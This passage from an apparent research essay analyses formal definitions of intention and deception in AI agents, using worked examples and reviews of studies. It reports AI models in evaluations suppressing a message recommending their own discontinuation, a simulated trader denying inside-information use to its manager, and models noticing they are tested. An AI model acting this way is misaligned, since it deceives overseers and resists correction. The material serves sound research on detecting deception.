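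The question is also about worlds that Bob cannot bring about, so we cannot answer it by observing his ordinary behaviour. We could ask Bob, or a language model, but the answer would also be behaviour. A system may give sensible answers about hypothetical choices without using the same preferences when it acts.

### Evidence from inside networks

To show that a system uses a model, researchers have to look inside it. Richens and Everitt describe work by Li and colleagues (2022) on a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network's activity contained a representation of the board. When the researchers changed this representation, the predicted moves changed to suit the new position, even when that position was unlike any in the network's training. This is much better evidence than just finding the representation, because it shows that the representation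 affects what the network does.

In principle, the same method could test intentions. If we found where Bob's brain represented the insurance payment and the destruction of the car, we could edit it so that he believed the payment was certain, and see whether he still wanted to burn the garage. We could then do the same with the destruction of the car. This would apply the definitions' guarantee within the agent's own model. It could distinguish the greedy Bob from the spiteful one without our having to choose a utility function for him.

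Researchers usually train a second program, called a probe, to translate a network's activity into statements about the world. Richens and colleagues warn, however, that it can then be unclear whether the model of the world is in the network, in the probe or partly in both. They also argue that experiments of the Othello kind risk circular reasoning, because expecting a system to respond sensibly to every edit comes close to assuming that it has a causal model. This is a fair objection to using such edits to prove that a complete model exists, but it matters less if the question is only whether a particular belief affects a particular decision.

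Researchers also train each probe for a particular network and environment, and Richens and colleagues note that it may need retraining if either changes. Ward and colleagues accept that the subjective causal models of real AI systems are hard to examine. A probe might reveal that a network represents something as real or as dangerous. This is useful evidence about the network's subjective model, but it is far less than the whole model that the definitions require.

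Even partial evidence could decide a case. For example, a developer might test an AI system's security skills by asking it to break into a computer network and telling it that everything is a simulation. If the developer has connected the system to the internet by mistake, the system might break into a real company's network.

Suppose the system's utility depends only on completing its task. It then intends to get into the target network, since it would not need to break in if access were guaranteed. Whether it intends to get into a real company's network depends on whether it believes the target is real. If it is certain that everything is simulated, it is in much the same position as Louis, who did not know whom he was running over. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that the target is real and continues anyway, it also intends to gain access if the target is real, although any harm to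 the company is still a side effect. The system's actions could be identical under either belief, so a judgment about its intent would depend on evidence about what it believed.

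## Testing an attributed intention by changing the environment

The fire is equally consistent with Bob wanting money and with him wanting to wreck Alice's car, and an assessor can seldom inspect the beliefs and preferences that would show which he wanted. But the assessor can change Bob's situation and watch what he does. If Bob hears that the insurer will pay whether or not the garage burns, and he then doesn't burn it, he probably wanted the money. Ward and colleagues use this idea to define intention a second way, without a utility function.

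### Intention as a change of policy

The definition describes a system by its policy oracle, a function Γ that gives the policy the system would adopt under each intervention on its environment. Γ(M) is its policy in the original model M. The system has to learn about an intervention before it chooses, as Bob does if the insurer calls him on Monday about Tuesday's fire.

Let π be Γ(M). Under Definition 13, the system behaviourally intends to cause the outcomes of O in setting e if there is a set of variables S that contains O, with a set of settings for each variable in S, such that

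Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M; S from π in W)

As in Definition 6, W is the collection of those sets of settings, e must belong to the set for every variable in O, and no smaller choice of variables or settings may have the same effect. In other words, guaranteeing the outcomes makes the system change its policy, and every part of the guarantee is needed for the change.

A lookup table that keeps the same policy however its environment changes therefore has no intentions. The lamp timer, for example, does not intend the sun to rise, because it would switch on the lamp even if the sunrise were guaranteed.

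Theorem 14 states that the behavioural definition agrees with Definition 6 under two assumptions:

(1) The oracle is robustly optimal, which means that its policy maximizes expected utility under every intervention, for one and the same utility function.

(2) The system adopts π instead of a reference policy π′ only if π has strictly higher expected utility.

The proof starts from the fact that guaranteeing what π would have produced anyway doesn't change π's expected utility. If π′ is still worse than π with the guarantee, an optimal system has no reason to switch to it. If π′ is now better, an optimal system must drop π. If the two tie, robust optimality permits either, but by assumption (2) the system will not keep π.

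The theorem matters because Definition 13 doesn't mention utility. If several utility functions satisfy both assumptions for the same oracle, they must all imply the same intentions, so an assessor's choice among them no longer affects the verdict. Neither restricting the variables nor preferring simple functions achieved this for Bob.

When an agent has more than one alternative, the theorem also requires a particular reading of Definition 6. Daniel, the philanthropist who chose program 1, would switch to program 2 if someone guaranteed the five schools, so by the behavioural definition he does not intend to support the clinics. Definition 6 gives the same result only if its minimality condition covers program 2 and doing nothing together, rather than doing nothing alone.

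### Why ties matter

Suppose Bob is robustly optimal for one of the five earlier utility functions, all of which make him burn the garage in the original model. The table shows his best choice under four interventions. "Either" means that his two options tie.

| Utility | Money guaranteed | Car's loss guaranteed | Both guaranteed | Payment reversed (I = 1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Either | Burn | Either | Do not burn |
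| C | Burn | Either | Either | Burn |
| I + C | Burn | Burn | Either | Either |
| D (action-matching) | Burn | Burn | Burn | Burn |
| I − ½C | Do not burn | Burn | Either | Do not burn |

If U = I and the money is guaranteed, Bob's utility is 1 whether or not he burns the garage. He can therefore still light the fire and be optimal for a utility function that counts only money. If he does, he intends to get the money under Definition 6 but not under Definition 13, because the guarantee didn't change what he did. Assumption (2) removes this disagreement by requiring Bob not to burn the garage when he gains nothing from it.

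If we replace every "either" with "do not burn", the three columns of guarantees match Bob's intentions exactly. The functions I and I − ½C then have the same pattern, and both imply that he intends only to get the money. The other three patterns differ, and so do the intentions that go with them.

Assumption (2) also prevents the opposite mistake of attributing an intention that Bob lacks. If Bob's utility were constant, he might arbitrarily choose to burn the garage, then arbitrarily choose to leave it alone once the money was certain. He would be robustly optimal, and the behavioural definition would imply that he intended to get the money, although he doesn't care about it. The published proof uses assumption (2) only for ties after a guarantee, but this case shows that it is also needed for ties in the original model.

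The assumption would be realistic if acting slightly lowered the agent's utility. Suppose lighting the fire lowers Bob's utility by 0.1. Once the money is guaranteed, burning is worth 0.9 to him and not burning is worth 1. Committing arson surely has some such drawback for a person, but sending one more message may have none for a program. The program's failure to stop is therefore weaker evidence about its intention than stopping would be.

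### Reversing the link

The last column of the table covers the insurer that pays a bonus to owners whose garages are still standing. Here, burning the garage forfeits the money, so with U = I, burning yields 0 and not burning yields 1. If Bob burns it anyway, that refutes the claim that he cares only about money, without any assumption about ties.

But he may still want the money. If U = I + 2C, burning yields 2 under the new terms and not burning yields 1. This Bob cares more about the car than the money, but in the original model he intended both.

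The reversal is a strong test if everyone agrees that utility depends only on the money and the car. If burning was also uniquely optimal in the original model and Bob is robustly optimal, either choice reveals at least one of his original intentions.

If he leaves the garage alone, he must like having the money and an intact car at least as much as having a wreck and no money. Suppose he had not originally intended to get the money. Then guaranteeing the wreck would have stopped him, but guaranteeing the money would not. He would therefore have liked the wreck alone at least as much as both outcomes together, and both together more than the money alone. This contradicts his choice, so he did intend to get the money. If he burns the garage, the same argument with the two outcomes swapped shows that he intended to destroy the car.

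Allowing action-matching utility weakens the result. If Bob still burns the garage after the reversal, he may have intended neither outcome, because someone who cares only about lighting the fire will light it under any terms. If he stops, we at least know that he doesn't burn garages for the sake of burning them.

### Choices that no utility function explains

A single policy is always optimal for something, but a set of responses to different environments may not be. Consider a system that makes these choices, with C = D throughout:

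| Payment | If it burns | If it does not | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| I = D | Fire and money | Neither | Burn |
| Fixed at 0 | Fire only | Neither | Do not burn |
| I = 1 − D | Fire only | Money only | Burn |
| Fixed at 1 | Fire and money | Money only | Do not burn |

If each choice is strictly best for the same utility function u, then

u(fire and money) > u(neither) > u(fire only) > u(money only) > u(fire and money)

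which is impossible. Adding the car doesn't help, because the car is destroyed exactly when there is a fire. Constant utility makes all four choices optimal, but only as ties, and assumption (2) does not allow the system to burn in a tie. So the oracle fails the conditions of Theorem 14 for every utility function over D, I and C.

Under Definition 13, this system still behaviourally intends to get the money, because it burns the garage in the original model but not when the money is guaranteed. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may ascribe intent to any oracle that adapts, and say that it suits a system better the more the system resembles a rational agent.

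With two possible choices in each of these four environments, there are 16 oracles. The requirement of one utility function excludes only two of them, the one above and its mirror image. The other 14 are each strictly optimal for some utility function over D, I and C.

More environments make the test harder to pass. The money and the car can each match the fire, be its opposite, or stay fixed at 0 or 1, which gives 16 environments and 2^16 = 65,536 oracles. Each oracle consists of 16 comparisons between a world with a fire and a world without one, and 6,902 of the oracles contain no cycle. If utility may depend only on the money and the car, and Bob leaves the garage alone when there is a tie, only 75 oracles remain, one for each way of ranking the four combinations of money and wreck, ties included. Changing the environment and restricting the variables together therefore exclude far more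 oracles than either does alone.

An assessor can undo this result by adding one variable to the model. Let R be 1 when the fire affects the payment and 0 when the payment is fixed. The system in the table burns exactly when R = 1. If utility is 1 when D = R and 0 otherwise, each of the system's choices is uniquely optimal and the cycle disappears.

The same method works for any oracle. R records which intervention is in force, and utility is 1 when the system does what its oracle prescribes for that intervention. This is action-matching utility with a table of policies instead of a single policy. We could exclude D, but C = D, so the assessor could write C = R instead, and the system would then intend to destroy the car.

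To prevent this, people have to agree that utility must not depend on a record of the test. This restriction is easy to accept for Bob, who has no reason to care which experiment he is in, but less obviously right for a language model, which sees a new prompt whenever an experimenter changes its situation and may well respond to the wording.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use similar experiments in *Discovering Agents* to decide whether something is an agent. Roughly, they count something as an agent if it would change its policy if it learned that its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but it would not adapt to a wider pipe. Unlike the measures based on simplicity, this test works even when a system has only two possible actions and its behaviour is too short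 to compress.

In the main example, a mouse stands on ice in the middle of three squares. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time. If the ice instead made the mouse slip three times in four, choosing left would get the cheese 70% of the time, and a mouse that had learned this from repeated trials would switch to left.

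The method pairs each variable with a second one, its mechanism, which determines how the first depends on its causes. Experimenters change one mechanism at a time and check whether the agent's policy changes. To separate ends from means, they repeat the test with the mechanism's variable cut off from its effects. The mouse adapts to changes in the ice only while its position affects whether it gets the cheese, so its position is a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, and the mouse adapts to changes in how its position leads to cheese, so the method labels getting the cheese as the utility variable.

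Suppose that the insurer pays Bob only because its inspector sees Alice's wrecked car. Bob would change his plan if he learned that the car was fireproof. But if the payment no longer depended on the car, a greedy Bob would stop caring whether it was fireproof, while a spiteful Bob would still care. The method can therefore distinguish them. It labels only the money as the greedy Bob's utility, whereas under Ward and colleagues' definition he also intends to destroy the car, as a means of getting the money.

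Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm recovers the correct graph under five assumptions, one of which is that agents break ties by a fixed order of preference among policies. This stops agents from choosing between tied policies on a whim, but if Bob's order puts burning first, he will keep burning after the money is guaranteed. The reversal still reveals his intention, because it gives him a strict reason to stop.

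The labels also depend on which variables the model includes. If the true utility variable is missing, the method labels its immediate causes as utilities. If a model of Bob included the claim form but not the money, the method would label filing the form as his goal.

A policy that is fixed at its creation may not adapt when its environment changes. For example, if someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat won't adapt. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Likewise, they count a policy together with its reinforcement learning process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy alone.

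Changing the environment can reveal influence that a graph doesn't show. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. On their graph, the system has no incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that developers would usually fit the model to past clicks. If people's opinions responded differently to recommendations, the model's predictions would differ, and training would produce a different recommender. The recommender and its training together therefore adapt to how people can be influenced, even if the recommender doesn't change after training.

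Including the creation process in a test of intention may show that training selected a policy because of an outcome, but it does not show whether the finished network has any intention of its own.

### Coins, ambulances and bananas

Ward and colleagues applied their definition to two agents trained on CoinRun. The first had trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers placed a coin in front of it, it carried on to the end, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. The second had trained with the coin in many different places. It no longer travelled to the end when the coin was in front of it, so by the same test it did intend to get the coin.

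The conclusion about the first agent is right, but the levels where the coin lay elsewhere support it better than those where the coin was in the agent's path, because running to the end then meant missing the coin. Once an agent has the coin, it may lose nothing by running on, just as Bob may lose nothing by burning the garage after the insurer has promised to pay. Ward and colleagues note that a full test would have to check every minimal set of outcomes containing the coin, which is infeasible. Their test shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself.

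The researchers froze both networks before testing them. The second went to the coin because the coin was visible on the screen, so strictly it followed a single policy with different responses to different screens. Ward and colleagues count this as adaptation. The same holds for language models, whose weights stay fixed while the prompt changes.

Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4, an early model by present standards, using changes to the prompt as interventions. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call emergency services and not treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to seek medical help.

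In another test, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit until the user mentioned a banana, then agreed that a banana was a good choice. When the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting. The apple case is a control, since Definition 13 guarantees only outcomes that the original policy would have produced. It shows that GPT-4 was not just reacting to the name of any fruit. When GPT-4 was also told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first steered towards "monkey" and changed course once the user had said it.

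The definition seems to give the wrong result in a third case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Guaranteeing that the user had this knowledge changed GPT-4's behaviour, so a naive application of Definition 13 implies that it had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4. It would then be like Louis, who did not know that the pedestrian was his uncle, and the definition would wrongly ascribe the intention to it. Or GPT-4 may have understood the instructions all along but weighed helpfulness against harmlessness differently once the prompt named the explosive, in which case, they say, the intention may have been real.

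The second reading supports the definition less than the paper suggests. If the word "C-4" changed how much GPT-4 valued harmlessness, the two responses come from different utility functions, and Theorem 14 requires a single one. As a control, the experimenters could name C-4 but say that the user does not know how to make it. If GPT-4 refused again, the guarantee that the user knew how to make it would have had nothing to do with the original refusal.

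### Larger tests of language models

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turned the behavioural definition into multiple-choice tests. In a typical question, a user has a headache, and the model might suggest a painkiller or rest in a quiet room. In the follow-up, the user has already taken a painkiller. A model scores a point for the intention to be helpful if it picks a helpful option the first time and a different helpful option the second. GPT-4, Claude Opus and the largest Llama and Mistral models scored almost perfectly, while the smallest models did worst.

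A model that answers at random will often change its answer too, which can be mistaken for intention. The researchers therefore removed most of the randomness from the models' outputs and looked for consistent changes over many questions. They acknowledge that GPT-4 wrote the questions, which makes GPT-4's high score somewhat circular.

Another set of questions concerned unethical means. A user wants a better job, and the only suitable one belongs to their superior. The model can advise the user to discuss their ambitions or to spread rumours about the superior. The model counts as intending the unethical means if it recommends spreading rumours in this case but not when other jobs are available. No model consistently showed this pattern.

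Llama-13b-chat had the lowest score for unethical intention, even though it usually recommended the unethical action in both situations. Its score was low because its recommendations didn't adapt when the situation changed, which is also why a lookup table has no intentions under this definition. The score may be correct as a claim about the model's reasons, but a low score on such a test is no evidence that a model is safe.

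*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment at the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers varied 12 features of 11 simulated workplaces and collected 628,653 responses from 23 language models, up to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In one workplace, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages can suppress one recommending that the company discontinue the AI. One of the 12 features was whether the misconduct would achieve its apparent purpose.

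This feature comes close to the test in Definition 13. If a model suppresses the message in order to stay in use, it should do so less often when suppressing it would make no difference. The feature had a small effect. Telling the model to pursue a goal, or giving it a conflict with the people around it, had much larger effects, and these were in the expected direction in 92% of the cases where they were significant. Järviniemi and colleagues interpret this as some evidence that consequences do not strongly drive the models' misconduct, compared with more conspicuous features of the story.

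They caution that they don't know whether the models believed what the scenario implied about the action's effects. Their scenarios also usually signalled those effects more subtly than the conflicts, which often took up several paragraphs, and a model that overlooks a change can't adapt to it, whatever its intention.

Järviniemi and colleagues also identify a problem with comparing a system's behaviour before and after a change. The models rarely misbehaved at first, so the researchers revised the scenarios until the models did. A prompt found this way is an extreme case, and almost any other prompt would produce less misconduct. Removing the threat to the AI is therefore likely to reduce misconduct even if the threat had nothing to do with it. Under Definition 13, this fall would look like an intention to avert the threat. The researchers reduced the problem by judging their revisions on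 random combinations of features.

### Intentions read from a record of behaviour

Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, define intention in a way that requires no interventions. They build a policy graph by watching an agent, dividing its situations into a finite number of states, and counting how often it takes each action and where each action leads. A human then proposes a desire, such as serving soup, and the strength of the agent's intention in a state is the probability that it will go on to fulfil that desire. Explanations use only intentions above a chosen threshold. A higher threshold makes the explanations more reliable but leaves more behaviour unexplained.

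They tested this on Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver onion soup, after observing 1,500 rounds. In one state, an agent held a dish in front of a finished pot, and its intention to serve had a strength of 0.505. The figure was low because the agent often gave up when its partner stood near the dishes and might take one. The graph also showed that picking up the soup would raise the figure.

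These scores are useful predictions, but we can't use them to separate aims from side effects. If we proposed both getting the money and destroying the car as Bob's desires, each would score 1, because his fire always produces both. The scores also depend on which desires the observer proposes. In one kitchen, the agent on the left could only pass ingredients across a counter. The soup depended on its help, but the observers attributed no intentions to it because they had listed only cooking and serving as possible desires.

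*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) applies the method to driving. At one moment, a car's intention to keep its lane had a strength of 0.993. Later, according to the analysis, accelerating and turning right would have best advanced a lane change, but the car braked. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues note that their graphs cannot support reasoning about unobserved transitions, and suggest having agents explore them deliberately. That would bring the method closer to a test by intervention.

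### Few interventions and larger tables

The behavioural definition requires more tests than anyone can run. With ten possible outcomes, there are 1,023 non-empty sets to guarantee, even before we vary the settings. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that a world model guides the agent, and derives bounds on what the agent will do in environments where nobody has observed it. There must be a limit to what we can predict without further tests. From the original fire alone, for example, we cannot predict whether Bob will burn the garage after the payment is reversed, because the greedy Bob will not and the spiteful one will.

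Many interventions on language models also change more than one thing. Adding a sentence about an ambulance changes the facts of the case, the tone of the conversation and perhaps whether the model treats the conversation as a test. In Järviniemi and colleagues' experiment, some models' outputs mentioned being tested, and features of the scenario affected how often this happened. Smith and colleagues add that in a plain conversation there is little distinction between what a model does and what it communicates, so its actions can't be used as an independent check on its words. They suggest studying models that act as agents, for example by writing and running code.

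Even in that setting, a failure to adapt has several possible explanations. An agent that ignores a moved goal may not want to reach it, may not know that it has moved, or may know and still choose badly. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) starts from the observation that different failures can produce similar behaviour. It examines how an agent's beliefs and preferences turn into actions in a grid world where the researchers know the best move in every state.

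A lookup table can also pass every test on a finite list. For the garage, it needs only 16 rows to store what a greedy Bob would do in each of the 16 environments. The table is robustly optimal for U = I, so under Definition 13 it intends to get the money, although, like Block's conversation machine, it only looks up its answers. If we think that intention requires working out consequences, no result on those 16 tests can establish it. An assessor could still try an environment the table's author did not foresee, such as one where the insurer pays only if a neighbour's garage burns. The table would have no row for this case, but a Bob who understood the new terms and cared only about money would leave his own garage alone.

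## What happens to verdicts of deception

The freedom to choose a utility function matters most when another judgment depends on intention, as judgments of deception usually do. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives the standard philosophical view that to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to form a false belief. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), by Francis Rhys Ward, Francesca Toni, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt, formalizes this view for structural causal games. As Sahbane and colleagues restate it, the definition has three conditions, which are that the speaker S intentionally causes the target T's decision, that T has a false belief about a proposition φ, and that S does not believe φ. A true but misleading statement can therefore be deceptive.

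Belief is defined by behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ was false. If it would act the same in both cases, its belief is "unidentifiable" from its behaviour, as *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* explains. For example, a cook who salts every soup without tasting it reveals no belief about whether the soup already contains salt.

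### A table that always prints "the bridge is open"

Suppose a lookup table controls a roadside display. It takes the state of a bridge as input, and its rows for "open" and "closed" both contain the message "the bridge is open". The bridge is open on 95% of days. A driver heads for the bridge if she reads that it is open and takes a detour if she reads that it is closed. Today the bridge is closed, but she reads that it is open and heads for it.

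We can check the intention condition by comparing the table with an honest policy that prints the true state of the bridge. The result depends on the utility function.

| The table's utility is 1 if | Always "open" | Honest policy | Honest policy, if the driver were certain to head for the bridge on closed days | Does it intend her to do so today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she heads for the bridge | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | Yes |
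| the message is "open" | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | No |
| she takes the right road | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | No |

The first row uses outcome-matching utility, and a similar function exists whenever the message changes what the driver does. The reference policy matters here too. The bridge is open on most days, so a driver who saw a blank display would probably head for it anyway. If we compare the table only with a blank display, the table does not intentionally cause her decision.

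The driver meets the condition on the target's belief. She acts as she would if she had seen that the bridge was open, and she would have taken the detour if she had seen that it was closed. The condition excludes some people who read the display, such as a photographer who wants a picture of the bridge. He would go there in either case, so he has no identifiable belief about whether it is open.

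The conditions do not, however, require the message to produce the false belief. Suppose the driver already thinks the bridge is open, and a system that knows it is closed gets her to go there by advertising cheap petrol beside it. All three conditions can hold, even though the advertisement did not affect what she believed about the bridge. Calling this deception could be reasonable if the system was concealing the closure, but it makes deception broader than causing a false belief.

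### Having no belief on the matter

The table prints the same message whether its input is "open" or "closed", so by the behavioural test it believes neither that the bridge is open nor that it is closed. Read literally, the condition on the speaker's belief is met, because a system with no belief about φ does not believe φ. On this reading, the table deceives the driver under the first utility function.

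We could instead require the speaker to believe that φ is false. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* has a similar requirement, counting an algorithm as deceptive only if its behaviour "would differ if φ were actually true". The table fails this test because it would print the same message if the bridge were open.

The stricter reading gives a better answer for the table but a worse one for some ordinary liars. Suppose a car dealer tells every customer that the car has never been in a crash. He has read the accident reports, but he would say the same about an undamaged car. If we look only at what he tells customers, we cannot identify any belief about a car's history, so he does not count as deceiving them under the stricter reading. His belief shows in other decisions, such as what he pays for a car that has been in a crash. The table makes no other decisions, but for a speaker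 who does, the stricter reading works only if the model includes enough of them.

### A game with known utilities

Sahbane and colleagues apply the definition to a game in which the utilities are given in advance. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its own type and chooses to defend or retreat. A second agent sees this choice, but not the type, and decides whether to attack. The second agent gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller gets 2 for avoiding attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

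In the equilibrium they examine, the signaller always defends and the other agent attacks only if it sees a retreat. The honest alternative is to defend when strong and retreat when weak. The table gives the signaller's utility, calculated from these payoffs.

| Signaller's type | Always defend | Honest policy | Honest policy, if a weak signaller were certain not to be attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
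| Strong | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Weak | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Expected utility | 2.9 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

A weak signaller that defends therefore intentionally causes the other agent not to attack. The other agent also falsely believes that the signaller is strong, since it acts as though it had seen a strong signaller and would have attacked if it had seen a weak one. Sahbane and colleagues conclude that the signaller deceives the other agent.

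The payoffs are part of the game, so the assessor cannot avoid this verdict by choosing another utility function. If the signaller had an action-matching utility function instead, it would not intend to prevent an attack and so would not be deceptive.

Like the bridge table, this signaller gives the same response to both inputs, so by the behavioural test it believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak. Sahbane and colleagues nevertheless count the condition on the speaker's belief as met, so they must be using the literal reading. On the stricter reading, their example would not be deception, at least for this one decision.

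Their second game does satisfy the stricter reading. The signaller sees a number, 0, 1 or 2, and the other agent bets on what it is. The signaller usually gains when the bet is correct, but one time in ten it gains more if the other agent bets on the next number up, counting 0 as the number after 2. A deceptive signaller usually reports the true number, but reports the next one in the exceptional rounds. The other agent still does best to bet on the reported number. If the true number is 0 in an exceptional round, the signaller reports 1. Had it seen a 1 in that round, it would have reported 2, so it is not acting as though the number were 1.

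Sahbane and colleagues also tested two ways of training the signaller not to deceive. The first removes the signaller's influence on the other agent's decision during training. This produced the best honest policy in the attack game, but in the number game the signaller learned nothing, because influencing the bet was its only way to gain. The second, shielding, checks each new policy for deception in every setting and rejects those that fail. It produced the best honest policy in both games, whereas training without either method produced deceptive policies. However, the games are tiny, and shielding needs a safe policy to start from. It also needs the right utility function, because a check that used action-matching utility would approve the signaller that always defends.

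### Deception without intention

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, avoid the intention condition by adapting a definition from research on animal signals. Under their functional definition, a signaller deceives a receiver if

(1) the receiver registers something, Y, from the signaller, which may be the absence of a signal;

(2) the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant that X was the case; and

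(3) X is not the case.

They leave out intention because it is difficult to ascribe to existing AI systems, and possibly to future ones. They still require that the system benefit from the message, to separate deception from error. An untrue message that does not benefit the system is a mistake, and developers may need different methods to prevent it.

The driver reads the display and heads for the closed bridge, which would be an appropriate response if the bridge were open. Whether the table deceives her then depends on whether it benefits. An assessor who may choose the table's utility function can make her arrival at the bridge count as a benefit by assigning it a value. The same choice satisfies the intention condition in the 2023 definition, provided the message made a difference to her decision. If the utility function can be chosen freely, intentional deception is therefore little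 more than functional deception with a condition on the speaker's belief.

Kenton and colleagues suggest measuring benefit by the training objective, which developers know. If a language model was trained only to predict the next word in existing texts, nothing a reader does later affects the training loss, so sending a driver to a closed bridge brings no benefit and counts as an error rather than deception. If the model was trained on drivers' ratings, a false but welcome answer might earn a higher reward. But Kenton and colleagues also allow measuring benefit by a goal inferred from the system's behaviour outside training, and choosing that goal brings back the original problem.

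### Recent definitions without intention

The functional definition in *AI Deception* also leaves out intention, but its formal version compares the receiver's belief with the signaller's own belief, not with the facts, so it gives no clear answer for a table that has no beliefs. The survey lists three signs that a false output is strategic and not just a hallucination: it becomes more likely when it is more useful to the system, it recurs in similar situations, and it affects what the receiver does. The bridge table shows the last two signs but not the first, since its message never changes. Checking for these signs comes close to testing intention by intervention, though the survey does not call it that.

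*The Secret Agenda* (2025) makes no assumptions about a system's beliefs, on the grounds that some other definitions of deception may anthropomorphize. It focuses on observable behaviour that could mislead people. But its list of misrepresentations includes "knowingly false information", which a researcher cannot identify without deciding what the system knows.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) defines deception still more broadly, as any outputs that reliably mislead others, including those caused by an inaccurate model of the world. This definition is sensible for a list of hazards, because a driver at a closed bridge needs a warning whatever caused the misleading output. It is much less useful for deciding whether a system was trying to mislead her.

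### Reasons for keeping intention

Smith and colleagues argue that intention matters because a system that deceives strategically may also try to defeat the tests meant to catch it. Developers can measure and reduce a habit such as flattery without deciding whether the system intends anything by it. Borrowing from research on animals, Smith and colleagues distinguish between a stick insect that cannot help looking like a twig, a dog that has learned to whine at the door when it only wants to play, and a poker player who bluffs because of what an opponent will think. We could test whether the dog is more like the poker player by seeing whether it gives up when its owner is clearly sceptical.

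Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, also keeps intention in the definition of deception, and illustrates why with a system that tosses two coins. One coin decides whether the system announces that it will trade on inside information, and the other whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and not admit it. This looks like a plan to deceive, but nothing in the system selects the combination for its effect on the user. An assessor who can choose any utility function could still count the coin-tosser as intending that effect, so including intention in a definition answers Shkolnikov's objection only if something constrains the utility function.

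*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adapts a definition from psychology, under which deception is a "deliberate attempt" to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. Its experiments look for intention in whether a model gets one kind of question about connections in a network wrong more often than another. Shkolnikov replies that such errors might come from limited ability, and that nobody has shown how misleading the user would help the model. The objection is fair, because a model can prefer one wrong answer without preferring the effect that answer has on the user.

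*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) adds a demanding condition on belief. To deceive, an agent must mislead another with false information while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts. The bridge table fails this condition under any utility function. The car dealer would still count as a liar, which he would not under the stricter behavioural reading.

### Signs, sensors and language models

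Each condition of the 2023 definition excludes something different. In the table below, the driver is misled and the assessor may choose any utility function.

| What tells the driver that the bridge is open | Can its effect on her count as intended? | Does it believe the bridge is open? | Is it deception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A painted sign | No, it has no alternative | No | No |
| The lookup table | Yes | No | Yes, on the literal reading |
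| A program with a broken sensor | Yes | Yes | No |
| A language model that relies on an old web page | Yes | Yes, if a closure notice would change its answer | No, if so |
| A language model that has recognised a closure notice | Yes | No | Yes |

The painted sign has only one policy. If the modeller adds the other messages that someone could have painted on it, the sign becomes equivalent to the lookup table. The person who put it up may also have deceived the driver, but that depends on that person's own beliefs and aims.

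The program with the broken sensor prints whatever the sensor reports. The sensor is stuck on "open", but if the program had received "closed", it would have printed "closed". So whatever its utility function, the program believes that the bridge is open and is merely mistaken. This verdict depends on treating the sensor as separate from the program. If we treat them as one device, it prints "open" in every state of the bridge and has no identifiable belief, like the table.

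The last row is the hardest to apply, because it can be unclear what a language model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and had great difficulty getting it to drop the claim. They think the prompt probably changed the model's belief about its identity, in which case the claim was not a lie. In more theatrical scenarios, telling the model to stop roleplaying almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again.

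A model may also have no earlier belief to contradict. Shkolnikov asked two models to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". The transcript up to that point was the same in every run, so the models could not have made different choices in different runs. When asked later what they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across the ten options. When the prompt had assigned a secret choice, they gave that choice a probability of about 99.9%. So a model that names one option and later another has not necessarily lied about its choice.

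Even when the prompt makes the facts clear, the assessor has to find out why the model misstates them. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, a simulated trader had used a tip about a merger, and its manager asked whether it had received inside information. The two models' preference for denying this was 33 and 13 percentage points higher when the manager did not already know about the tip. This is evidence that the chance to mislead her affected their answers, whereas it would never affect the coin-tosser's. The effect depended heavily on wording, falling to 8 points and 1 point when the question was phrased negatively.

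The goal in the prompt did not explain the models' answers well. Telling the trader to maximize returns made denial more likely even when denial would forfeit the gains. In the positively worded version, the increase was 3 points for one model and 4 for the other. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory because the models did not reliably represent the payoffs in these conditions. If the result holds, an assessor who used returns as the models' utility function would wrongly explain at least some of the denials.
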